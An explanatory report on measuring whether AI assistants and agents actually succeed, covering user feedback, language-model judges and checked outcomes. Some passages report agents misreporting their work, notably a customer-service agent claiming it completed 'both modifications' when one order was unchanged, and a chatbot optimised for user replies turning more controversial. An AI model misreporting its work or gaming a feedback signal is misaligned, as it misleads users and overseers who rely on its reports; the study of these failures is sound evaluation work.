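In WildFeedback, thanks were easier to label than complaints, as both people and GPT-4 agreed better on satisfaction than on dissatisfaction. Thanks and praise use a small set of familiar words, whereas complaints range from "that's wrong" to a polite restatement of the original request. Complaints are still useful because the user usually names something a labeler can look for in the reply. Users seldom do this when they give thanks, and when they write nothing about the reply, the labeler has to guess.

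Reporting the share of replies that drew an explicit complaint is therefore safer than converting follow-ups into a satisfaction rate. The complaint share is a narrower measure, but readers know what it counts.

### Reading satisfaction from a model's internal state

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that Alibaba developed to score every conversation with its assistant. BoRP uses a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while it reads the text, because asking a large model to write a judgment of each conversation would be expensive.

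The method runs the conversation through the model twice, once followed by a prompt for a high score and once by a prompt for a low score, and subtracts one hidden state from the other. Both states contain the same information about the topic, so the subtraction should mostly remove that information and leave the model's representation of quality. A simple regression, fitted to 700 conversations that experts had scored from 1 to 5, converts the difference into a score.

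BoRP's scores agreed with the experts' at 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The same model reached only 0.62 when it wrote out a score, and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max reached 0.73. A smaller version of BoRP matched Qwen3-Max and cost about $4 per 100,000 conversations, compared with $124 for Qwen3-Max. At that price, a company can score all its traffic and detect small differences between two versions of an assistant.

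However, the 0.80 measures agreement with experts who read the conversations, not with the people who had them. The two can differ a great deal. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked users of a personalized research tool which of its outputs they liked, and had four language models predict their answers. The models saw the same papers and highlights as the users, plus six worked examples, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

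Sun and colleagues also warn that BoRP may work less well in single-turn conversations without explicit feedback. This suggests it depends partly on the same clues as SPUR. BoRP can detect those clues more cheaply, but only when the user has left some.

### When the user says nothing

Most conversations contain few or no signals of whether the user got what they needed. The 2024 study's automatic labeler found feedback in 115,312 of the million LMSYS conversations, or about 12%, and many of those were false positives. WildChat also has about a million conversations, most of them with a single turn, and GPT-4 found signals in roughly 19,000, or about 2%, which is little more than the share that get a thumbs rating.

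Users often say nothing after a bad reply. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, mentioned in the same study, annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases of negative feedback. People may complain more to today's assistants, which can act on a correction, but a user who gives up has no reason to explain why.

Users often stop replying after a good answer too. Researchers who study web search use the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the results page already showed the answer, such as tomorrow's weather. Before they recognized this, it was natural to count every search without a click as a failure. An assistant gives its whole answer in the conversation, so almost any successful conversation can end without further action from the user. Search researchers can at least learn from the clicks on other searches, but most chat products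 record hardly any clicks.

Some customer-service products take the opposite approach and count a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Suppose 1,000 customers contact such a product. Two hundred confirm that the answer helped, 300 ask for a person, and 500 leave without replying. The reported resolution rate would be 70%. The true rate could be anything from 20%, if all the silent customers gave up, to 70%, if they were all satisfied.

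This definition is most defensible for simple questions, such as a store's opening hours, where people who did not get an answer would probably ask again. It is weakest when it is hard to reach a person. If a company hides the button for contacting staff, and 100 of the 300 customers leave instead of looking for it, the reported rate rises from 70% to 80% even though the company has helped no more people.

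The same event may count as a failure for a chatbot built for conversation. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested several signals from users of BlenderBot, a social chatbot made by Meta. One signal counted a reply as good if the user wrote back and as bad if the user left. A customer who closed the window after getting a refund would therefore count as a failure, even though the customer-service definition would call that a success.

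Neither rule should apply to a general assistant, whose users come both for quick answers and for long conversations. An evaluator would do better to label silence as unknown, then check whether the user came back with the same problem within a few days, or ask a small random sample of silent users whether they got what they needed. If 100 of the 500 silent customers answered and 60 said yes, the estimate would be 50% (200 confirmed plus 60% of 500, out of 1,000), assuming the other 400 were similar. The product could report that figure next to its 70%.

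### Training models on follow-up signals

An assistant trained on a follow-up signal may learn to produce the signal without helping anyone. Pang and colleagues tested this with 3.1 million BlenderBot replies. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get the desired reaction. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one the classifier rated most likely to get that reaction. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for bad behavior.

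| Reaction the chatbot aimed for | Net preference over the original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

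Net preference is the share of comparisons that the new replies won minus the share they lost. Aiming for any reply at all was the worst choice. It made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, possibly because provoking someone is a good way to get an answer, and it didn't make people like the chatbot more. Aiming for long replies gave the best net preference but also made the chatbot less friendly. Aiming for joy halved controversial replies. That may be good in small talk, but an assistant that avoids unwelcome facts, such as the one the user with the visa question needed, would also get more joyful replies.

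Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of users' complaints could improve a model. They collected exchanges where users had given negative feedback and had a stronger model write two new replies, one based on the original request alone and one that also used the complaint. Training on the replies that used the complaints improved results on a benchmark of short questions written by people, but not on one with longer, more complex requests. The researchers concluded that such feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

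One comparison suggests that the scoring was part of the problem. On the LMSYS conversations, a model trained to rate replies scored the version that used the complaint higher only 19% of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. A reply written to suit one user will often look worse to a judge who doesn't know what that user wanted.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) examined this point using errors whose correct fix was known. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts and had another model insert four kinds of error. For example, a database instruction to delete inactive accounts might lose the condition limiting it to those accounts and so delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of what was wrong.

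The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. Even a message that said only that something was wrong helped, by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

The researchers then took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which answer was better. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers, the judge chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, and otherwise preferred the answer that still contained the error or rated the two equal. When Qwen3-8B had written them, it chose the corrected one 80.9% of the time, probably because the errors that the smaller model failed to fix without feedback were easier to detect.

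With complaints from real conversations, the judge chose the answer that addressed the complaint 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. These two figures are less certain because the automatic check of whether an answer had addressed the complaint agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real ones.

The judge was most likely to miss a correction of a planted error when a similar model could not fix the error without help. A user's complaint may be the only sign of such an error in the transcript, and an evaluator who removes the follow-up messages before asking a model to grade the replies would lose that sign.

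## Judging whole transcripts with a language model

Users don't comment on most replies, so an evaluator who wants a label for every conversation needs another source. A language model used as an outcome classifier can label a million conversations, including those whose users left without commenting. But it usually has only the transcript. To mark the visa answer in the example conversation as wrong, it would need more accurate information about the visa rules than the assistant had.

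Whoever builds a classifier has to define the labels, write the prompt, and decide how much the model sees and whether it reasons before answering. They also have to test the classifier against human labels, revise it, and then stop changing it.

### Defining the labels

Microsoft has published the full prompt for the completion classifier that Tomlinson and colleagues used on Bing Copilot conversations. The model summarizes the user's main task, explains in one sentence whether the chatbot was able to complete it, and picks one of the three labels already described. "Complete" means only that the chatbot completed the task, and "partially complete" means that it made progress without finishing.

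Tomlinson and colleagues count only "complete" as a success and treat partial completion as a failure. This keeps half an answer from counting as help, but it makes the success rate depend heavily on the line between "partially" and "fully", which is often a matter of taste. In the earlier example with 600 complete and 150 partial conversations out of 920, counting the partial ones as successes would raise the rate by 16 points.

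None of Microsoft's three definitions includes whether the answer was correct. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, explicitly excludes correctness in one of its published judge prompts, which has the model check whether a reply follows every explicit instruction, "regardless of the overall quality or correctness of the response". This is a sensible way to measure instruction-following if someone measures correctness separately, but reporting the result as a success rate would count wrong answers that follow the instructions as successes.

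*K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real requests from scientists, uses a much stricter standard. Its judges decide whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up, judging as a paying scientist would and not as "a benevolent grader". They also tag failures such as declaring the work done too early, presenting numbers the agent never computed, or ignoring files the user attached. The tags give a judge specific failures to look for, which probably helps more than an instruction to be strict. The no-follow-up standard doesn't suit every request, though. The first cover letter would fail it because the user then asked for a shorter one.

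Finer scales don't necessarily add information. Tomlinson and colleagues also had people and a model rate how much of a given type of work Copilot could help with, on a six-step scale from "none" to "complete". Agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 between pairs of people and from 0 to 0.49 between the model and a person, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The samples were small, but if two people can't agree on whether something is "limited" or "moderate", a model's choice between the two means little.

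A bad definition often leads to disagreement about one kind of conversation, such as the chats without a concrete task in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. Adding a label for those chats will probably help more than switching to a stronger model.

### Deciding what the model sees

A short excerpt of a conversation may not give the judge enough context to interpret the request. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) classified a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. API requests aren't linked to earlier ones, so each record is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. The classifier rated 67% of the app conversations and 49% of the API records as successful.

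Appel and colleagues suggest that people in the app may do better because they can clarify and correct course. That is plausible, but the judge also had less information in the API records. A reply that completes step three of a ten-step job can look unfinished to a judge that sees only that step. The problem has probably grown since then. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that its coding agent, Claude Code, had come to generate a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and each call gets its own task label, so the success rate for these calls doesn't measure how often whole jobs succeed.

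A transcript can also omit the outcome. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites for users with different personas, and compares several kinds of ratings with actual task success. Raters in the user's position who saw only the final reply and the open tabs judged 58% of Claude Opus 5.5's failed tasks complete. When they also saw the resulting state of the site, they judged 31% complete. For each of seven agents, this share was at least 17 points lower when raters saw the site's state. Those ratings cover only tasks that change the site, so part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks.

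For six of the seven agents, an outside judge was worse at telling successful tasks from failed ones than the raters were with either view. Its chance of rating a successful task above a failed one was 49% to 66%, depending on the agent, compared with 50% for guessing. Evaluators who have records of what the agent did, such as the finished booking or the changed file, should therefore include them in what the judge reads.

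Deciding whether to show the judge the user's later messages is harder. They can reveal a failure that the judge would otherwise miss, for example when the user reports that the code crashed. But a judge that reads "ok thanks" will probably lean toward success, even if the user was only being polite and the task wasn't completed.

One way to measure how much the user's reactions affect the judge's labels is to label the same conversations with and without them. Suppose that removing the reactions changes 80 labels out of 1,000 from success to failure. The replies alone were not enough for the judge to label those 80 conversations successes, so people should read some of them before anyone relies on the higher success rate.

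### Reasoning, testing and freezing

Evaluators can have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses a label, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Microsoft's one-sentence explanation is a short version of this. Written reasoning lets a person who checks the labels see whether the model misunderstood the task, and it may help the model with questions that take several steps. But it also makes each label more expensive, and a model can write a persuasive reason for a wrong label. If the reasoning doesn't bring the labels closer to people's judgments, there is little point in paying for it on a million conversations.

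To make that comparison fairly, an evaluator needs two sets of human-labeled conversations, one for revising the prompt and one for testing it at the end. Tomlinson and colleagues did this for the classifier that matches conversations with work activities. Three of them labeled 195 conversations. The team tuned the prompts on 95 and did not use the other 100 until all the full-scale runs had finished. For users' goals, the classifier's kappas with the three labelers were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.42 on the first set and 0.44, 0.35 and 0.38 on the second. The drop was small, so the team had not simply fitted the prompts to the first set.

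Without a second set of conversations, an evaluator can mistake luck for an improvement in the prompt. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on a different random sample of 100 conversations. The best of them will score about 87% by chance. Testing them all on the same 100 conversations shrinks the effect, because the prompts will share many of their errors, but does not eliminate it.

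The test set also has to contain enough failures. If 15% of conversations fail, a random sample of 100 includes about 15 failures, and an estimate of specificity (the share of failures that the classifier correctly labels) could easily be off by 20 points or more. A common solution is to oversample the conversations that the classifier labels as failures and reweight afterwards, as in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*.

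After the final test, the evaluator keeps the prompt, model version and settings fixed so that a change in the success rate reflects the conversations and not the classifier. Tomlinson and colleagues name the dated version of GPT-4o-mini they used to label completion and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. However, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which relies on model-assigned labels for WildChat conversations, warns that results from commercial services still vary at a temperature of zero. Labeling the same sample twice shows how many labels change.

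Companies also replace the models they use as judges. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify conversations in one edition of its Economic Index and Sonnet 4.5 in the next. According to Appel and colleagues, such a switch can change the labels, although the effects tend to be modest. Researchers can measure the change by labeling the same conversations with both models. If the success rate on those conversations is 72% with the old judge and 75% with the new one, an apparent three-point improvement in the next report could be entirely due to the switch.

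### Anthropic's task success measure

In January 2026, Appel and colleagues introduced task success as one of five simple measures of how people use Claude, which they call "primitives". Claude assesses whether Claude completed the task, and Anthropic publishes the full prompts for all the measures in an online appendix. The data came from one week in November 2025.

The researchers first wrote several candidate classifiers to measure each concept. For the Claude app, they compared the classifiers' labels with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts. Anthropic had permission to read these transcripts because the users had given feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They then revised the classifiers that needed it and dropped those that performed badly.

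A simple classifier matched the human ratings of task success better than a complex one. This may be because every extra condition in a prompt is another point on which the model and the rater can disagree. A rater who forms an overall impression of a transcript is also more likely to agree with a model that does the same. If so, the result shows that the simple classifier is better at reproducing one person's impression, but not necessarily at recognizing success.

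The researchers next compared versions with and without chain-of-thought prompting. They kept chain-of-thought only for the three measures where it substantially improved performance: how long the task would take a person alone, how long it took with Claude's help, and how much autonomy the user gave Claude. The task success classifier therefore gives a label without reasoning first.

Appel and colleagues claim only that the classifier's success rates are directionally accurate. If one kind of task gets a clearly higher rate than another, it probably does succeed more often, but neither rate is exact. This claim is reasonable, given that they tested the classifier against one person's ratings of a small, unrepresentative sample. The rates can support a statement such as "Claude does better at everyday personal tasks than at software development", but not that Claude fails exactly a third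 of the time.

The report's main argument for its measures is that they are related to one another in ways that make sense. For example, harder tasks have lower success rates. This is some evidence that the classifier works, but the same pattern could appear if the model tends to rate hard tasks as failures regardless of the outcome, or can't tell from a transcript whether a long piece of work was finished. The report's outside checks concern other measures, so they don't show that Claude can tell a successful conversation from a failed one. Claude's time estimates correlate with the time that software tasks actually took, and its estimates of the education needed to understand a prompt correlate with the education of workers in the relevant occupation.

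### Microsoft's classifier and users' thumbs

Tomlinson and colleagues compared their completion labels with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each work activity, they calculated the share of conversations that the classifier labeled complete and the share of ratings that were positive. The correlation between the two was above 0.75. Copilot scored relatively low on both measures for creating images and analyzing data.

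The correlation suggests that the classifier picks up something real, although Tomlinson and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for true completion.

But the correlation does not show that the completion rates themselves are accurate. If three activities had completion rates of 90%, 80% and 70% and positive ratings of 70%, 60% and 50%, the correlation would be perfect even though the two measures differed by 20 percentage points for every activity. The correlation also does not show that the classifier labels individual conversations correctly, and the two people who checked its labels on WildChat often disagreed with it.

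A classifier can be poor at judging individual conversations and still rank activities correctly, because errors partly cancel out in an average. Suppose it recognizes 80% of successes but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, and that 90% of writing conversations and 60% of data-analysis conversations truly succeed. It will report a success rate of 76% for writing (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4) and 64% for data analysis (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4). The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 12. The ranking is reliable only if the classifier's error rates are about the same for both activities. If it were much more lenient about data analysis, perhaps because it can't check the calculations, it could rank that activity first.

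Comparing the model's judgments with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might not expose such a bias. Users who can't check a calculation may also approve a wrong one, in which case the ratings and the model would agree because both made the same mistake.

Microsoft has since used the same three labels on workplace conversations. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 105,000 conversations from a week in February 2026 with M365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It gave each work activity in a conversation its own completion label instead of labeling the conversation as a whole. This is an improvement for conversations with several goals, because a good letter and a wrong visa answer can get different labels.

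Counts and colleagues cite the study of Bing Copilot as evidence that their labels are valid, on the grounds that the measures are identical. However, they used GPT-4.1-mini instead of the earlier models, labeled activities instead of conversations, and studied employees instead of the general public. Privacy rules kept anyone from reading the raw workplace conversations, but the researchers could still have tested the new version on public chats. Without such a test, the Bing study's correlation with thumbs feedback is evidence only about a closely related classifier.

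### The end-marker method

All these classifiers need a definition of success and some human labels to test it against. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, describe a method that needs neither. It relies on the idea that finished conversations end in recognizable ways. The method has four steps:

1. Collect conversations from one application, most of which reached the user's goal.
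2. Add a special end marker after the last reply in each.
3. Train a small language model to predict the last reply and the marker from everything that came before.
4. Give the model a new conversation without a marker and see what it predicts next.

If the model predicts the end marker, the method labels the conversation complete. If it predicts further turns, the label is incomplete, and those turns suggest what remained to be done. For example, if an assistant has found a flight but not booked it, the model might continue with the user asking for the booking. In symbols, the method assumes that

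P(end marker | finished conversation) > P(end marker | unfinished conversation)

Soroka and colleagues also assume that each conversation has a single goal and that most conversations succeed. They argue that if failures were frequent, people could find them by reading a few transcripts. The second assumption matters because a model trained mostly on failures would learn that conversations normally end in failure.

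The table shows how often each model gave the right label. It compares models with 8 billion parameters, which are small and cheap to run, with a judge that has 70 billion.

| Conversations | 70B judge | 8B model without extra training | 8B model trained on the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chats (LMSYS) | 43% | 74% | – |
| Programming help | 53% | 59% | 47% |
| Insurance underwriting | 95% | 80% | 91% |
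| Online shopping | 92% | 66% | 92% |
| Databases, computer terminals and knowledge bases | 97% | 52% | 98% |

In the last two rows, a small trained model did as well as a judge almost nine times its size. Accuracy on the insurance conversations fell from 91% to 70% when the researchers left the marker out of the training.

However, these results are little evidence of whether a model can detect wrong answers. In every row but the first, the researchers made the "incomplete" conversations by cutting off complete ones at a random turn, so the test measures whether a model notices that a conversation stopped early. If an assistant books the wrong flight and says goodbye, the conversation still ends normally.

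The public chats are a more realistic test, because people labeled 100 of them by hand. The published figures imply that about 69 of the 100 were complete. The small model correctly labeled about 59 of those 69 but only 15 of the 31 incomplete ones. Its accuracy of 74% is only a little better than the 69% it would have got by labeling everything complete. The large judge made the opposite mistake, catching about 26 of the 31 incomplete conversations but accepting only 17 of the 69 complete ones. An accuracy figure alone therefore does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh.

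No version did well on programming help. Soroka and colleagues explain that users in these conversations often got their answer in the first turn and then asked follow-up questions, so another question was always plausible and the conversation had no clear end. Many conversations with a general assistant are like this. The method seems best suited to agents that follow a set procedure, such as placing an order, where a missing last step is easy to recognize.

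### Known errors

Soroka and colleagues list several biases that earlier research found in language-model judges. Some favor longer replies, and some favor text that is predictable to them. Small changes in the prompt's wording can also change the labels.

The preference for predictable text is a particular concern when a model grades its own family, as Claude does in Anthropic's measure. A model tends to find text predictable when it could have written it, so it may rate replies from a related model too highly. An evaluator can look for this by having judges from two families label the same conversations. Suppose judge A passes 82% of the conversations with assistant A, which is from its own family, and 76% of those with assistant B, which is from judge B's family, while judge B passes 78% and 80%. Each judge favors the assistant from its own family, judge A by 6 points and judge B by 2.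 They can't both be right about which assistant is better, and only labels from people or evidence from outside the conversation can settle it.

A shared gap in knowledge is harder to find, because judges from every model family may have it. If both models learned the visa rule from the same outdated website, they will agree on the wrong answer.

Soroka and colleagues propose a way to detect some doubtful answers without knowing the right one. They map all the replies that a model could give to a prompt with at least a certain probability. If the replies branch into many different answers, at least some of them are probably wrong. They had no record of which answers were wrong, so they could not test this. Even if the method works, it can only expose errors the model is uncertain about, because the replies of a model that has firmly learned a wrong deadline, for example, will not branch.

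The visa question shows how these weaknesses combine. The table gives the label each approach would probably assign if the judge doesn't know the rule.

| What the judge decides | Likely label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply followed the instructions (AWS) | Success | The user asked a question and got a direct answer |
| Whether the chatbot completed the main task (Microsoft) | Complete | The main task is probably the cover letter, and the visa question also got an answer |
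| Whether a demanding user would need any follow-up (*K-Bench*) | Success | The user accepted the answer and asked nothing more about it |
| Whether the conversation looks finished (end marker) | Complete | Thanks and good wishes are a normal ending |

Asking the judge to reason first would not necessarily help. It could correctly write that the user asked about the filing date, the assistant gave a clear answer and the user accepted it, and still assign the wrong label.

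A stronger model is more likely to apply the rule correctly, and a judge that can look up the official guidance is even more likely to. For claims the judge can't check, the evaluator can add a label such as "depends on an unverified fact". Fewer conversations then get a definite outcome, but the visa answer doesn't count as a success merely because nobody objected to it.

Undetected errors also distort comparisons between versions of an assistant. Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 700 succeed, 200 contain failures the judge detects, such as the reply "I'm not sure about that", and 100 contain errors it misses. The judge reports a success rate of 80% when the true rate is 70%. If a new version replaces 100 of the detected failures with confident wrong answers that the judge misses, the reported rate rises to 90%, while the true rate stays at 70% and 100 more people receive false information.

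## Comparing apparent success with checked outcomes

The visa answer in the example conversation would probably pass every measure described so far, because somebody has to look up the deadline to find the mistake. Several studies have made this kind of check on thousands of conversations that a person or a model had also judged. Comparing the checks with the judgments shows how far apparent success can differ from the real outcome.

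### What can be checked

| Request | What an evaluator can check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Whether the tests pass and whether the user keeps the code | Faults that no test covers |
| Refund an order | Whether the database shows the refund | Whether the customer was told the right terms |
| Solve a math problem | Whether the answer matches a known solution | Whether the student could solve the next one |
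| Say when a visa form is due | Whether the answer matches the official rule | Whether the user files in time |
| Write a cover letter | Its length and the facts in it | Whether it persuades an employer |
| Respond to someone worn out by a job search | Nothing of the kind | Whether the user felt any better |

Software can make the first three checks automatically, but a person has to look up the visa rule. No record or test can establish whether a poem, a chat or a kind word succeeded. Most requests to a general assistant are closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Few ChatGPT messages, for example, ask for technical help. The evidence below comes almost entirely from programming and customer service, so it applies directly to only a small part of ordinary use.

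Much of the customer-service evidence relies on τ-bench, a set of simulated tasks for an airline and an online store. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. The agent succeeds only if the two match, which might require moving a customer to the right flight, for example. A newer version, τ²-bench, can also check whether the agent took the expected actions and whether its messages contain required information.

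These checks can be wrong too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review one agent's work on 112 tasks from τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 11 tasks. In eight of these, the benchmark had marked a success as a failure. For example, one customer canceled two flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check searched its message for $1,628, a total that included the canceled flights. In the other three, the benchmark had marked a failure as a success. One customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred them to a human without returning anything. The task was marked as a success because the database was supposed to stay unchanged.

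Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing may be fairly common. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that did nothing would pass the database comparison. Some of these tasks are presumably requests that the airline's policy forbids. The correct outcome is then a refusal, which is a success for the airline but leaves the customer without what they asked for.

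Even so, a database check is usually more dependable than a language model's verdict. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 95 verdicts from LiveMCPBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, and the experts disputed 29 of them. The researchers also built a system that checks the records first and uses a language model only for matters such as tone. The model can't overturn a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of the system's 420 verdicts and found the other 19 too strict. The researchers tested the system on their own tasks, though, so it may do less well elsewhere.

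### Verified success in Claude Code

In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues at Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people worked with Claude Code. The sessions ran from October 2025 to April 2026. The researchers could not ask users whether they had got what they wanted, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and assigned three labels:

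- **Judged outcome:** whether the user succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what they set out to do, or had no clear goal.
- **Success signal:** how strong the evidence of success is, from none to several hard signals. Evidence includes passing tests, code commits that match the work, and explicit confirmation from the user. (A commit saves a change to the project's history.)
- **Failure signal:** how strong the evidence of trouble is, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or complaints.

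A session counts as a verified success if the model judged it successful and found at least one hard signal of success. For example, a session qualifies if Claude fixes a login bug, the tests pass, and the user commits the fix. If the user closes the window right after the fix without running anything, the model may still judge the session successful, but the success isn't verified.

The researchers excluded the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. They also had the model rate how much expertise the user showed in the task. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

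| User's expertise | Verified success | At least partial success | Verified as a share of at least partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% | 19% |
| Intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% | 30–36% |

These rates are adjusted to compare sessions that share the same month, kind of work, subject, estimated value and type of user (software professional or not).

The two measures are about 60 points apart for every group. This gap includes partial successes and full successes that left no evidence, so it isn't the share of sessions that only seemed to succeed. For example, someone who asks how a piece of code works and reads a good explanation has had their need met, even if they never run a test or commit anything.

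Verified success therefore depends partly on users' habits. Suppose novices and experts both succeed in 60 of every 100 sessions, but novices run tests or commit code after a quarter of their successes and experts after half. Their verified rates would be 15% and 30%, close to the published figures. Experts probably do succeed more often, since the model also classified only 8–9% of their sessions as failures, compared with 23% for novices. But that comparison relies on the model's classifications alone.

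"Verified" also overstates the evidence for some of these sessions, because the user's own confirmation can count as verification. Managers had the highest verified rate of the ten largest occupational groups, slightly above software engineers, but Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for. A wrong answer could count as a verified success if the user writes "perfect, that works". A separate rate for sessions with a commit or a passing test would be useful.

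Among sessions with verified evidence of trouble, 60% of novices' sessions and 80–81% of intermediate to expert users' sessions still ended in at least partial success. An error message or a complaint partway through is therefore poor evidence that the whole session failed. Verified success was much rarer in these sessions, at 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices also gave up more often. In 19% of their troubled sessions, the model judged the outcome a failure and Claude had written no code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts' troubled sessions tended to involve more valuable and probably harder work, so these figures may understate how much expertise helps.

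Anthropic compared some of the model's labels with telemetry, the software's automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions the model labeled as code work contained code changes. This is good evidence that the model can identify the type of work, but it doesn't show that the work succeeded, since a changed file may still contain the bug. The labels also matched a stronger model's labels in most sessions, although both models could make the same mistake.

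The researchers acknowledge that they can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the ground truth. They also left out automated use of Claude Code, which is a substantial share of the total.

### How much of the code users keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, about 69% of them with Claude Code. The developers worked on public projects and had installed a tool that links each session to the code they later committed, so the dataset shows part of what happened after each session. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Two people who rated 100 of the sessions were about as favorable, with 88 scoring at least 50 on average.

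Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users discarded 29.8% of the code, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest. In 45.7% of turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

A developer may ask for two designs and keep the better one, so discarded code is not always a sign of failure. Committed code can also have problems. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, users kept more of what it produced (65.0%), but this code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The researchers note that users may have kept more because they checked less. A commit shows that the user accepted the code, so it is better evidence than a polite reply, but it doesn't prove that the code works.

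Missing sessions may also make the ratings too high. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and never recorded, and each deserved a score of zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. Developers who choose to publish their sessions are early adopters, so their results may not hold for other users.

### GAUGE and the satisfied customers whose tasks failed

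In customer service, the database often shows whether the agent did what the customer asked. In *GAUGE*, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) used this to test how companies that build such agents commonly choose which version to release. One language model plays the customer, another scores the conversation, and the company releases the version that scores higher. The researchers ran 25 agents through about 3,700 τ²-bench conversations and compared the scores with the benchmark's own checks. The agents were 14 models from six providers, most of them run at two randomness settings.

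A panel of three rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7 to gauge what people would think of such conversations. The raters saw only the messages between customer and agent, not the task or what the agent did in the database. An average rating of at least 5 counted as satisfied.

| Panel's rating | Conversations | Failed the task | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 110 | 63 | 57.3% |
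| All | 150 | 86 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction therefore gave no information about whether the agent had done its job. The raters agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79), so they weren't answering at random. They also rated how respectful, clear and helpful the agent seemed and whether they would return. For each of these ratings, between 56% and 64% of the conversations that scored at least 5 had failed.

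With only 40 satisfied conversations, the 57.5% could easily be off by 15 points. The correlation between ratings and success across all 150 conversations is stronger evidence. It was slightly negative (−0.15), which, in a sample of this size, makes a clearly positive true correlation unlikely.

For example, one customer asked how many kinds of T-shirt the store sold and wanted all their pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt in polyester. The agent listed the options and reported that it had completed "both modifications". The customer left satisfied and the panel gave the conversation 5.5, but the agent had left one of the orders unchanged, which a rater could not have known from the visible messages.

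The high failure rate is not good evidence of how often customer-service agents typically fail, because the sample contained unusually many conversations that read well but achieved nothing. The 150 transcripts appear to come from 12 versions of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired, for example by cutting conversations off after a few steps. The version with the tightest step limit never completed a task, but its replies were helpful until they were cut off, and the panel gave it an average score of 4.64, one of the highest of the 12.

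### What a judge gains from seeing the task and the actions

Bodhwani and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the conversations of all 25 agents. Unlike the panel, this judge had access to the customer's task and every action the agent took. Its instructions ranked policy compliance above solving the problem. Of the 1,460 conversations it scored 5 or higher, 292 (20.0%) had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. When the same model played an ordinary shopper with access only to the messages, 32.7% of the conversations it rated satisfying had failed.

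Access to the evidence clearly helped, but comparing 20.0% with the panel's 57.5% exaggerates how much, because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. In what appears to be the panel's own sample, 30 of the 63 conversations that the judge accepted had failed. That 47.6% failure rate is only about 10 points lower than the 57.3% rate for the whole sample. The judge also gave full marks to the conversation about the T-shirts, although it had access to the actions.

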